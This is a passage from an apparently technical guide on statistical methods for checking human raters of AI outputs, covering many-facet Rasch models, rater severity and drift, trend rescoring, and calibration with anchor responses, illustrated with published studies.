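A low fit value is harder to interpret. It may come from a rater who overuses the middle of the scale, from a halo effect, or from two raters who confer. A high value may also come from unusual outputs rather than an unreliable rater. Cong and colleagues used this possibility to find cases that were hard to judge. They fitted the model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries, then averaged the unexplained differences for each summary and criterion. By this measure, coherence was hard to judge more often than relevance (57% against 43%).

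### What the thresholds reveal

Thresholds should normally rise with the score, so that a 4 requires more quality than a 3. When they don't, they are disordered, and at least one score is not the most likely at any level of quality. Suppose that on a three-point scale the first threshold is 0.5 and the second is −0.5. Even at the quality level that most favors the middle score, raters choose it only 23% of the time and each of the other two scores 38% of the time.

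The answer "unsure" behaved this way in the chatbot ratings, where the most likely answer went directly from "no" to "yes" as harm increased. Niu and colleagues suggest dropping "unsure" or defining it more clearly. Agreement statistics can miss the problem. Sachdeva and Boudol found that AI raters had disordered thresholds on some questions despite high agreement. The model doesn't mathematically require ordered thresholds, so disorder is a reason to examine the scale but doesn't by itself make the estimates invalid.

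The basic equation gives all raters the same thresholds. A common extension gives each rater a separate set, which can reveal centrality. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale needs a very bad output to give a 1 and a very good one to give a 4, so the lowest threshold falls and the highest rises. A large standard deviation of a rater's thresholds is therefore a sign of centrality, as Eckes and Jin (2021) explain in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*.

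For example, suppose a rater of average severity (zero) has thresholds of −3, 0 and 3 instead of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The expected score falls from 3.09 to 2.84 for an output of quality 1 and rises from 1.91 to 2.16 for an output of quality −1, even though the rater's severity is the same.

Estimating separate thresholds requires more data. Linacre's rule of thumb is at least 30 scores for each rater, output or criterion being estimated, and at least 10 for each point on the scale. If raters almost never give a 1 or a 2, as often happens with AI outputs, the estimates of the lowest thresholds will be very imprecise.

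### Fifteen raters and 19 summary-writing systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested whether adjusting for raters would change a comparison of AI systems. They used 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for its research on training models to summarise. The 15 raters described earlier had scored summaries of 639 news articles for content coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Most of the 19 "systems" were AI models, but the set also included human-written summaries and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

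For 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Scores bunched at the maximum of 7, which probably lowered these figures.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish compared three ways of ranking the systems:

- By mean raw score, a model called T5 came first among the AI systems. A model trained on examples of news summaries came second, and one trained with human feedback came third.
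- A partial credit model, which is a Rasch model for ordered scores with no rater terms, moved the human-feedback model up to second place.
- The many-facet model, with severity and separate thresholds for each rater, put that model and a smaller human-feedback model above all the others. They also ranked above the human-written summaries.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to the raters. The people who scored the leading human-feedback model tended to be severe, and one of them also overused the middle of the scale. They conclude that a developer who relies on raw averages could choose an inferior system.

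The new ranking is less certain than that conclusion suggests. The human-feedback model had already moved up one place under the partial credit model, so differences between raters can't explain the whole change. Converting scores to logits stretches the ends of the scale, which may have helped a system with many near-perfect summaries. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a consistently harsh rater would lower all 19 scores about equally, which shouldn't change their order much.

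Another reason for caution is that they fitted the model separately to each system, because a version with a term for the system could not be estimated. Severity in each fit is relative to that fit's raters, so each fit has its own zero point. Unless the zero points are linked, a higher estimate for one system could partly reflect a different zero point. They could probably have avoided this by fitting one model to all the summaries and then averaging the estimates for each system, since the raters overlapped enough to connect the summaries.

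Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept. They note that four criteria are few for such a model, that some estimates of rater behavior came from small samples, and that a larger study with more criteria is needed. The study shows that the choice of analysis can change which system ranks first, but without an independent measure of quality, it cannot establish which ranking is right.

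### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. In the summary data, the four criteria were closely related, and a single factor fitted them reasonably well. This is only weak support, because one of the four was overall quality and a halo effect would also make ratings on the criteria closely related. In the chatbot data, a single factor fitted the six safety questions poorly, and the questions on misinformation and political affiliation were only weakly related to the rest. A single safety estimate would then combine different problems, so a chatbot that invents facts could get the same estimate as one that insults people.

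The model also assumes that scores are independent once quality, criterion and severity are accounted for. Four scores that one person gives after one reading are unlikely to be fully independent. If they aren't, the estimates look more precise than they are.

Severity must also be additive, which means that a rater is equally harsh towards all outputs and on all criteria. The Council of Europe chapter tested this by looking for combinations whose scores differed from what the model predicted. It flagged only 4% of rater-candidate combinations but 19% of rater-criterion combinations. Many raters were stricter on one criterion and more lenient on another. In AI evaluation, an unblinded rater who favors the newest model violates the same assumption. That rater's average severity may be zero even though their scores bias every comparison between the old model and the new one.

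An analyst can add a term for a combination, such as rater and criterion. It is best to choose these terms in advance, because if the analyst tests hundreds of combinations, some will stand out by chance.

The basic model gives each rater one severity for the whole data set, but a rater's severity can easily change. Most of Congdon and McQueen's essay raters changed in severity within a week. If a rater is half a logit too lenient in March and half a logit too harsh in June, the model may estimate a severity of zero and adjust nothing, unless the analyst adds terms for time. Severity also changes from one output to the next when raters judge an output by contrast with the previous one.

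### Whether to blame the data or the model

Statisticians have argued for decades about what to do when scores don't fit a model. Followers of Rasch require the data to fit the model, as Sachdeva and Boudol describe it, whereas in most of statistics a poor fit is a reason to choose a better model. Rasch analysts therefore treat a poor fit as evidence about the raters, the criteria or the concept being measured. Andrich (2002), in *Understanding resistance to the data-model relationship in Rasch's paradigm*, likewise holds that the case for Rasch models doesn't depend on their accounting for any particular data set.

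The argument rests on invariance, which means that a comparison between two outputs should not depend on which raters or criteria were used, and a comparison between two criteria should not depend on which outputs were scored. Andrich (1998) argues that letting criteria differ in how sharply they separate good answers from bad ones destroys this property. Suppose that "no invented references" separates them sharply and "clear writing" does so only slightly. The references criterion could then be the harder one for weak models and the easier one for strong models, so neither criterion would be harder in general. A follower of Rasch would revise or remove a criterion whose sharpness differed from that of the others.

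Critics reply that the world may not be so orderly. *Rasch still does not fit*, part of a dispute over educational testing, points out that the Rasch model is only one of infinitely many that an analyst could fit. It cites an example by Goldstein (1980) in which another one-dimensional model fitted the data just as well but gave very different ability estimates for individuals. A good fit therefore doesn't prove the estimates are right. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, answer that measuring an amount requires a single dimension of more and less, and that Rasch analysts routinely check their data for further dimensions. Andrich, in *Controversy and the Rasch model*, suggests that the two sides hold incompatible paradigms in Thomas Kuhn's sense, which would explain why neither has persuaded the other.

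Researchers have extended the model in many ways. Eckes and Jin used a version by Jin and Wang (2018) that multiplies the thresholds by a number representing each rater's centrality. A value of 2 would turn thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5 into the −3, 0 and 3 of the earlier example. In two sets of essay scores, allowing for centrality changed the rank order of candidates. In simulations, Jin and Wang found that ignoring centrality biased the estimates when raters showed it, while allowing for it did little harm when they didn't.

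Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, extend the model much further. They object that the basic model assumes that raters are equally consistent, that their severity is constant and that item order has no influence. In their version, raters can differ in consistency and in how severely they treat particular items. The previous item can also affect the next score, and raters can become better or worse at distinguishing levels of quality as they go on.

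Hierarchical rater models split scoring into two stages instead of adding terms to the basic model. An AI system first produces an answer of a certain quality, and raters then perceive that quality with some error. This matters when several people score the same answer, because a basic model with one quality term for the whole system treats each extra score as new evidence about the system. Those extra scores can only establish how good that one answer is, so raters have to score more of the system's answers to learn how good it is overall.

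For a small AI evaluation, the Rasch side has the better advice, which is to re-examine the rubric and the outputs first when scores don't fit the model. Adding terms can make a model fit almost any set of scores, including scores from a rubric that nobody understood. Small panels also rarely provide enough data for elaborate models, and Mignemi and colleagues themselves note that drawing conclusions about raters in general is difficult with about five raters.

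But the Rasch approach is dangerous if it leads an evaluator to discard scores because they don't fit the model. The one virologist who gives a fluent protocol a 1 may be the only rater who noticed that it would fail. If the misfit remains after the evaluator has checked for such cases and fixed the rubric, it is reasonable to extend the model and report the results with and without the extension.

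### One rater, or nothing but top scores

With a single rater, the model can't separate the rater's severity from the quality of the outputs. The zero point is usually set at the panel's average severity, so a lone rater's severity is zero by definition, and the "adjusted" scores are just the raw scores on a different scale. The model can still estimate which criteria are harder, and infit can still identify erratic scores, but neither can be used to tell whether the rater is harsh. Estimating severity requires a second rater for some of the outputs, or some outputs whose quality is already agreed.

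A larger panel has the same problem when its raters all err in the same direction. If all 15 raters are a logit too lenient, the model still sets their average severity to zero, and every output looks a logit better than it is.

An output that gets a 4 out of 4 from every rater on every criterion has no finite best-fitting quality. With the thresholds from the worked example and a rater of average severity, the probability of a 4 is 92% for an output of quality 4, 99% for quality 6 and 99.8% for quality 8. Raising the quality always makes the perfect scores more likely, so the best fit is infinite. Similarly, a rater who gives every output the maximum has no finite best-fitting severity, because lowering the severity always makes those scores more likely.

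Programs either leave out outputs that received the top score from every rater or assign them a large but arbitrary value. Bayesian versions of the model produce a finite estimate because they start from an assumption about how quality is distributed. But the scores show only that the output is near the top, so the exact estimate depends on that assumption and would be the same if the output were much better.

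## Telling rater drift from real change in the model

The basic many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a single severity, so it can't register drift. To add time, an analyst divides the scoring into periods, such as days or sessions, and estimates every rater's severity separately in each one:

ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = output quality − criterion difficulty − severity of this rater in this period − threshold k

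A simpler version adds one term per period, shared by all raters. It can show that a panel has become stricter on average. But if half the raters become 0.5 logits stricter and the rest become 0.5 logits more lenient, the shared term stays at zero.

Adding terms doesn't by itself separate rater drift from change in the AI model. If the June session contains only new outputs, the two sessions are as disconnected as two panels that share no outputs. To connect them, the analyst needs either a set of outputs that raters score in both sessions or raters whose severity the analyst is willing to treat as constant.

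Questionnaires have the same problem. A person's answers can change because the person has changed or because they now read the questions differently. *Measuring Change over Time with a Rasch Rating Scale Model* (1997) proposes separating these two causes by anchoring, which in Rasch analysis means holding some values fixed across occasions so that the measurements share one scale. Most methods for detecting rater drift come from essay scoring.

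### Severity, accuracy and use of the scale

Raters can change in severity, in accuracy or in how they use particular scores, and each kind of change needs its own index.

The usual index of drift in severity is the change in a rater's severity between two periods, divided by the standard error of that change. Suppose a rater's severity is −0.1 logits in March and −0.6 in June, each with a standard error of 0.15. The change is −0.5 and its standard error is √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21, so the index is −2.4. Analysts commonly treat values beyond ±2 as a sign of drift. In a panel of 40 raters, about two would pass that limit by chance.

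Accuracy is how closely a rater's scores follow the quality of the outputs. An analyst can measure it in each period as the average distance between the rater's scores and the agreed scores for the same outputs. Accuracy can get worse while severity stays the same, for example if a tired rater scores some outputs too high and others too low.

To check whether raters' use of the scale has changed, the analyst estimates the thresholds separately for each period. Suppose a rater of average severity uses a scale from 1 to 4 with thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5 in March. By June the rater has grown reluctant to give a 4, and the top threshold has risen to 2.5. The chance of a 4 falls from 30% to 14% for an output of quality 1, but for an output of quality −1 it was already below 2%. The change therefore lowers a strong AI model's scores more than a weak one's.

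Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested Rasch indices of this kind on simulated scores, where they knew which raters had changed. The indices helped find primacy and recency effects and changes in how much a rater favored the middle or the ends of the scale, particularly when the effects were at least moderate. False alarms stayed close to the expected rate. Practice and fatigue were much harder to detect, and the chance of flagging an affected rater exceeded 50% only when the effect was very large.

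One likely reason is that practice and fatigue mostly change how widely a rater's scores scatter, and scatter takes more data to estimate than an average does. Suppose a tiring rater's typical error grows from 1.0 to 1.2 points. With 50 scores in each period, that growth is only about 1.3 standard errors. An evaluator would need roughly 240 scores in each period for an 80% chance of detecting it. A few dozen scores with no sign of fatigue are therefore weak evidence that the rater stayed alert.

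### Advanced Placement essays

Drift is especially hard to detect in Advanced Placement exams, which US high-school students can take for college credit, because only one reader scores each essay. To link the readers, Wolfe, Myford, Engelhard and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, had every reader score copies of the same benchmark essays along with the ordinary ones. A panel of highly experienced readers had chosen the benchmark essays and agreed on their scores before live scoring began. The researchers also recorded when each reader started and finished every packet, so they could follow changes in severity, accuracy and use of the scale over time.

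Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed scores from the 2002 English Literature examination. Some readers' accuracy changed significantly as scoring went on, while others changed how they used particular scores. An evaluator who tracked only the readers' average severity could have missed both changes.

A specialist who scores AI outputs alone is in much the same position as these readers. Including a few benchmark outputs in every session would provide the missing connection. The benchmarks work only if their agreed scores are sound, which depends on how the evaluator chooses them.

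### Linking sessions through common raters

When two scoring sessions have no outputs in common, an evaluator can try to link them through raters who took part in both. *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time* (O'Neill, 1999) describes the procedure for performance tests. The analyst compares the common raters' severities in the new session with their earlier ones. If the raters keep the same relative positions, the analyst assumes none has changed and uses them to place new raters on the old scale. If one or two have moved, the analyst treats them as new raters and links the sessions through the rest.

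The method can fail when several raters' standards shift together. Suppose raters A, B, C and D score version 1 of an AI model in March and version 2 in June. The mean scores from A and C rise by 0.8 points, and those from B and D rise by 0.2. These scores could result from either a 0.2-point improvement in the model with A and C becoming 0.6 points more lenient, or a 0.8-point improvement with B and D becoming 0.6 points stricter.

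O'Neill suggests checking the raters' history, because those who were steady in earlier sessions are less likely to have changed. He also advises using enough common raters that a few unstable ones stand out. If eight of ten raters agree, the other two are probably the ones who changed. But the eight may have changed for a shared reason, such as reading the same impressive outputs all spring. If all ten became more lenient by the same amount, their relative positions would stay the same, and analysts using this procedure would attribute the whole rise in scores to the AI model.

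### Trend rescoring

Trend rescoring checks for rater drift using stored outputs, which don't change between sessions. Raters score some outputs from an earlier session again in a later one, unmarked and mixed in with the new outputs.

This is enough to finish the example of the rater whose mean score rose from 7.2 for version 1 in March to 8.0 for version 2 in June. The evaluator picks 20 of the 100 March answers at random and hides them in the June batch. Suppose their average score rises by 0.5 points. This rise is the estimate of the rater's drift:

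0.8 (total change) − 0.5 (change in the rater) = 0.3 (change in the model)

However, 20 answers give only a rough estimate, because some will gain two points on rescoring and others will lose one. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, their average has a standard error of 1.0 / √20 = 0.22. The 95% interval for the drift is then about 0.06 to 0.94, so the change due to the model could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.74. The rater has probably become more lenient, but version 2 could be much better than version 1 or slightly worse.

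In this example, the noise in the two session means doesn't widen this interval further, provided that two scorings of the same answer differ only by the drift and random noise. The March scores of the rescored answers enter both the total change and the estimated drift, so part of their noise cancels. With 100 answers in each session, this cancellation exactly offsets the noise that the session means add. The interval applies only to these 100 questions, and a claim about other questions would be less certain.

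Rescoring more of the March answers narrows the interval. If the estimated change in the model stays at 0.3 points, the results are:

| March answers rescored | Standard error | 95% interval for the change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | −0.14 to 0.74 |
| 43 | 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 |

About 43 rescored answers would therefore be just enough to conclude that version 2 is better, but the estimate would probably change as the sample grew. If the true improvement is 0.3 points, an evaluator would need to rescore about 87 answers for an 80% chance of an interval above zero. If it is 0.1 points, they would need about 780, so 100 questions would be far too few.

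Once the rater has rescored all 100 March answers, the evaluator can ignore the March scores and compare the June scores for version 1 and version 2. This doubles the work in June, but for a small evaluation it may take less time than resolving a dispute about the result.

Trend rescoring always compares the two versions by the later standard. In the earlier example of invented references, it would show a 0.4-point improvement by the June standard, although the two versions were equally good by the March standard.

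The blinding precautions described earlier matter here too, because a rater who remembers the March scores will make the drift look smaller than it is.

### Which outputs to rescore, and how to test the result

An evaluator who rescores equal numbers of good and bad outputs to check every part of the scale can find drift where there is none if they analyze the scores in the obvious way.

Suppose a rater passes 80% of outputs and is somewhat inconsistent but doesn't drift. On a second reading, the rater passes 90% of the outputs that passed the first time and 40% of those that failed. In a random sample of 100 outputs, 80 pass the first time. On rescoring, 72 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20 pass, so the total is still 80. If the evaluator instead picks 50 passes and 50 fails to rescore, 45 + 20 = 65 of them pass. The pass rate seems to have risen from 50% to 65%, and a paired t-test, which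 checks whether the average change differs from zero, gives a clearly significant t of 3.1.

The rise comes from how the evaluator picked the sample. Some of the fails scored low by chance the first time, and fails make up a much larger share of the sample than of the original session. Rescoring only the outputs that got a 10 would produce the opposite error, because many of them would lose points even if the rater hadn't drifted.

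Donoghue and Sgammato studied this problem by simulating test scoring under 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 50 to 1,000 rescored responses. The paired t-test kept false alarms under control only when the rescored sample had the same mix of scores as the original session. When the sample had equal numbers of responses at each score, false alarms were far too common.

They recommend tests that take each original score separately. These require a second set of scores from the first session, which shows how much scores vary when no time has passed. In the pass-fail example, the evaluator would find that 40% of March's fails passed on a second reading in March and that 40% passed in June, so there is no sign of drift. The same comparison for the passes gives 90% both times. The analyst then combines the comparisons into one statistic:

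E = Σ wₖ (mean June rescore − mean second March score) / √(Σ wₖ² sₖ²)

For each original score k, wₖ is how common that score was in March and sₖ is the standard error of the difference between the two means. Values of E far from zero indicate drift. The false alarm rate averaged about 2%, whichever way the sample was chosen. Across all simulations in which scoring had changed, the test detected the change 79% of the time. It was nearly certain to detect a shift in the standard of a full standard deviation of response quality, but much more likely to miss smaller shifts with only 50 responses.

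Because scores are ordered categories, Donoghue and Sgammato also tried versions based only on which of two scores is higher. These were slightly less likely to detect drift. In an earlier paper, *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift*, Sgammato and Donoghue (2018) studied a test of whether the overall distribution of scores is the same in both sessions. That test ignores the order of the scores and is subject to the same sampling problem.

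For most AI evaluations, a random sample and a paired t-test should be enough. The more elaborate tests are worthwhile when some scores are rare but important. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing program, picks half of its rescored responses in proportion to the original scores and half in equal numbers from each score, partly to have enough examples of rare scores to find out what went wrong. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities might do the same for the few outputs with the highest scores. A lone rater who plans to use the more elaborate tests also has to score some outputs twice in the first session.

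### Hidden repeats within a session

Evaluators can also hide repeats within a single session to check whether a rater is consistent. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of a phrase that AI models overuse in scientific writing. Two researchers each labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing whether each use came from a 2019 or a 2026 paper. They worked through two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers.

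The first annotator gave 61 of 80 repeats the same label as before, and the second did so for 67 of 80. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, while the second changed two to it and none from it. On this evidence, neither annotator had drifted much.

Yet the second annotator found 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so the change seems to have happened between the two days. The hidden repeats couldn't detect this change because each repeat was in the same batch as its original. The two batches contained different items, and a test for a steady rise over the whole labelling order gave a p-value of 0.07, so chance may explain some of the jump.

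The annotators later labelled another set that included 2026 uses from other papers. The first annotator's rate rose from 11.5% to 17.9%, while the second annotator's fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The first annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase from reading so many examples. The order was random within each set, so such changes should affect all sources about equally. Zamaraeva and colleagues advise comparing rates within a set.

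### An AI interviewer scored for five months

The most detailed study of drift in the evaluation of a single AI system is by Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*. They analysed scores for Zara, an AI system that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, about one batch every two weeks.

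The rubric had nine criteria: conversation structure, interruption handling, latency, speech pacing, coherence, audio-video synchronization, freezes, audio quality and the outcome of the interview. Each criterion was a short checklist, scored by the share of items passed. The index was the average of the nine scores. Reviewers also rated their overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session.

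Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in one batch. Within the same batches, B's scores on the index were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in the index, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

B's arrival hid an improvement. When the mix of reviewers changes, the raw average changes as follows:

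change in raw mean = change in the AI system + change in B's share × B's severity + noise

B scored none of the recordings in the 9 May batch and 43% of those in the 10 August batch. B's larger share lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. Over the same period the adjusted index rose by 0.48, so the raw mean rose by only 0.13. For the whole study, the raw trend was practically flat, at 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjustment it was 0.102 a month, and the smoothed estimate of the total rise was 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07.

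A's scores alone need no adjustment for B. They rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, slightly more than the adjusted trend, so the improvement doesn't depend on the adjustment.

### Differences between criteria

B's severity varied by criterion, so no single correction would have worked for all of them. B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than A on latency but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure. The two reviewers agreed on synchronization, freezes and interruptions. They tended to agree on whether something had happened, such as a frozen picture, and to differ on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. B was more lenient than A about critical failures, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often in the same batches.

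The gap on the index also varied, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations over the nine batches that both reviewers scored, which is more variation than chance would readily produce. Zhang and Esposito consider a constant gap a good enough approximation for estimating a trend over several months, but a poor one for judging a single batch.

Scores on most criteria had little room to improve. The typical criterion received full marks in more than 90% of recordings, and pacing, coherence and freezes did so in 98% or 99%. These three showed no trend, but a trend would have been hard to see with so few deductions. Much of the improvement came from conversation structure, where the share of interviews with at least one deduction fell from 63% to 23%.

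The smoothed rate of critical failures followed a different course, rising from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in early May and then falling to 2.5%. A system update on 12 April may have improved the structure of conversations while introducing new faults. A defect in the recording system could also have made some interviews look worse than they were.

The overall impression didn't clearly follow the index. Zhang and Esposito describe it as drifting down on reviewer A's scale while the index rose, but their estimates show a slight upward trend that is indistinguishable from zero. Around the April update, the overall impression fell by 0.43 standard deviations while the index rose by 0.20. This difference could come from a reviewer becoming harder to impress or from a fault that the checklist doesn't cover.

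Recordings from a test version of the interviewer suggest that the checklist missed some problems. The average impression score fell from 8.5 to 3.9 between the spring and early summer, while scores on most of the nine checklist criteria barely changed. Impression scores for the live version stayed flat over the same weeks, so the raters probably had not become stricter in general. Engineers' work on how the test version reconnected after a dropped call may have caused the decline.

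### Drift that both reviewers share

The adjustment assumes that reviewers A and B didn't change together. If the interviewer never improved but both reviewers became more lenient by 0.1 standard deviations a month, the gap between them would stay the same, A's scores would rise, and the adjusted trend would be almost exactly what the study found. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish such drift from a change in the AI system. They assume it didn't happen because the rubric and the reviewers stayed the same. But a stable rubric isn't much reassurance, since O'Connor and Cheema's raters became more generous under a fixed scale.

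The timing of the improvement is also a reason for caution. The largest single jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last logged update to the live system. Zhang and Esposito suggest that the April update took time to show its full effect, that someone made a change without logging it, or that the applicants were different. The share of interviews for software jobs had risen from 17% in March to 27% in May. But the jump also came just after B started work, and scores could have risen because the two reviewers discussed cases and settled on a more lenient reading of the checklist. The study contains no evidence that this happened, but its design couldn't have detected it.

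Trend rescoring could have tested this. The firm had the March recordings, so it could have hidden 100 of them in A's August batch. If the differences between A's two scores for the same recording had a standard deviation of 0.8, the drift estimate would have a standard error of 0.08, small enough to easily distinguish a drift of 0.53 standard deviations from no drift.

Zhang and Esposito also estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. After about five weeks without new scores, uncertainty about the interviewer's reliability would be as large as the 0.20 change around the April update. The 95% interval is wide, from 1 to 21 weeks. Any undetected drift in the reviewers would also make the interviewer look less stable than it was.

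### What support tickets can corroborate

Complaints from job applicants are evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers. From 5 May to 17 September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, and by about 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews. A reviewer who becomes more lenient can't make applicants complain less, so the drop suggests that the interviewer improved at least somewhat.

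The interview tickets can't show how much of the 0.53 rise was real. Only some people who have a bad interview complain, and that share can change with the mix of applicants. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April but only 44% in August. Zhang and Esposito think that applicants without a contact at the firm may be more willing to complain, in which case the real improvement would be larger than the tickets suggest. The number of interview tickets also grew, though more slowly than the number of interviews or technical tickets, so the result depends on those being fair comparisons.

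The timing matches only loosely. The ticket records start in May, so they can't confirm what the reviewers saw in March or April. Tickets per interview rose in June and July before they fell, but the index had already made its largest jump by 1 June. Two series that both improve over a summer will show the same direction of change wherever the analyst divides the period, even if their causes are unrelated.

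## Anchor responses and recalibration

Trend rescoring measures how far a rater's standard has drifted. Testing organisations try to prevent this drift mainly by training and checking raters with anchor responses. Essay scorers have used this procedure for decades, but there is little evidence on how well it keeps their standards steady. Researchers have only recently begun to use parts of it for AI outputs.

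### From range-finding to live scoring

Before raters start, experts read a broad sample of papers and agree on a score for each, a step called range-finding. In *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, a guide from the US testing organisation ETS, McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021) advise using several experts, because a paper without a clear agreed score can cause errors later. It helps if the experts first score alone. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, Raczynski (2014) kept the experts' independent scores for a statewide writing test in Georgia, as well as the final ones, to see where the experts had disagreed. A paper that three experts scored 4, 6 and 8 is a poor example of a 6, even if they later agree on that score.

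The experts then choose anchor papers for each point on the scale. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend papers that reach the same score in different ways, because a rater who has seen only one kind of good essay may mark down other kinds. They also recommend including odd cases, such as off-topic answers, so raters know how to score them or when to pass them to someone more experienced.

Raters study the rubric and the anchor responses, practise on more responses, and take a qualifying test. The test should cover the whole scale, or at least the most common scores. Raters who fail often get a second attempt, and those who fail again may have to retrain or leave.

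A short qualifying test makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose a rater has to match the agreed score on at least 70% of the papers. The chance of passing depends on how often the rater would match it in the long run:

| Long-run match rate | 10 papers, one attempt | 10 papers, up to two attempts | 40 papers, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 62% | 13% |
| 80% | 88% | 99% | 96% |

The second attempt lets nearly all the good raters pass, but also most of the weak ones. A longer test separates the two groups better. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011), 45 raters scored 75 essays from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, and then another 100. Raters who were more accurate on the first set tended to be more accurate on the second. A ten-essay test put raters in the same category as the 75-essay test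 87% of the time.

Once live scoring starts, raters receive some pre-scored papers among the ordinary ones, and supervisors compare each rater's scores with the agreed ones. Supervisors may also rescore some of a rater's papers, which ETS calls backrating. This is easier to arrange, but it compares the rater with one supervisor's opinion rather than an agreed score. When a rater falls below the standard, the organisation can retrain or remove that person, check a sample of the papers they have already scored, or have others rescore them.

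### Thresholds

McCaffrey and colleagues illustrate these checks with two tests. The first is a writing test that experienced raters score every day on a scale from 1 to 5. The second consists of short social-studies answers, which people score only during an annual trial of new questions.

| Check | Writing test | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden checks in live work | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| Raters per supervisor | 12 | 6 |
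| Weighted kappa with agreed scores | Investigate outside 0.78–0.85 | Investigate below 0.80 |
| Weighted kappa between raters | Investigate outside 0.73–0.83 | Investigate below 0.75 |
| Exact agreement at which experts review a hidden check | Below 60% | Below 80% on a 0–1 scale, below 70% on a 0–2 scale |
| Change on rescoring old papers | More than 0.25 points at any original score | Not used |

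The short-answer test has more frequent checks because its raters work only intermittently. AI evaluations that come in bursts around model releases are more like this test than the writing test.

An evaluator shouldn't copy these numbers. McCaffrey and colleagues say that no single threshold suits every test. Exact agreement is usually higher on a short scale than on a long one, and weighted kappa is usually lower. They also advise stricter thresholds when more depends on the scores.

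Another problem with the 0.25-point rule is that it groups old papers by their original score, which exposes it to the sampling error that Donoghue and Sgammato studied. Suppose the average score is 3 and two readings of the same paper correlate at 0.8. Papers that first received a 5 would then average about 3 + (0.8 × 2) = 4.6 on a second reading, and the rule would flag drift even if the panel's standards had not changed.

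Small evaluations need a much higher share of hidden checks. If a rater's scores scatter around the agreed ones with a standard deviation of one point, about 32 checks are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift. If one paper in 20 is a check, an essay rater reaches that number after 640 papers. At the same rate, a specialist who scores 100 AI outputs would see only about five checks, too few to reveal anything but a large error. Adding 32 checks to 100 new outputs would make checks about a quarter of everything the specialist reads.

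### Does recalibration keep raters steady?

Ricker-Pedley's result supports using calibration to choose raters. It doesn't show that taking the calibration test makes anyone more accurate, because good raters would do well on both sets anyway.

Wendler and colleagues tested the effect of calibration more directly by having 46 experienced GRE raters score up to 630 essays each and varying how often the raters calibrated. The effect of first-day calibration seemed to last for at least three scoring days, and they concluded that calibrating less often than daily was unlikely to reduce accuracy. However, in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found that GRE raters were less accurate in live scoring the longer it had been since they last scored. An evaluator who scores one model in March and the next in June should therefore recalibrate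 raters before the June session, although nobody has measured how much accuracy raters lose after three months without scoring AI outputs.

The best-known attempt to correct drift during scoring was inconclusive. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods as they scored an essay from California's Golden State Examination. "Table leaders" received feedback on severity, interpreted it and passed it on to the raters. Harsh and lenient raters both drifted towards the mean. But a planned comparison with a control condition failed, and Hoskens and Wilson believed that the table leaders had contaminated it. The leaders could easily have passed on what they learned from the feedback to raters who weren't supposed to receive any.

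Without a clean control group, we can't tell whether feedback caused the convergence. Raters who work together may start to score more alike even without feedback. Chance also contributes, because a rater who looks unusually harsh in one period will usually look less harsh in the next. Raters who move towards the group's average may also not be returning to the agreed standard, since the average may have moved too.

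An AI developer with enough raters could run a better trial by randomly assigning raters to recalibrate or not, giving the two groups separate supervisors, and comparing their scores on outputs that neither group had seen.

### Practice with explained scores

Frame-of-reference training is the most studied way of teaching raters a standard. A trainer explains what each score means, and the trainees score a practice example. The trainer then reveals the reference score and explains the reasons for it. Most of the research comes from workplace psychology, where raters judge how well people do their jobs.

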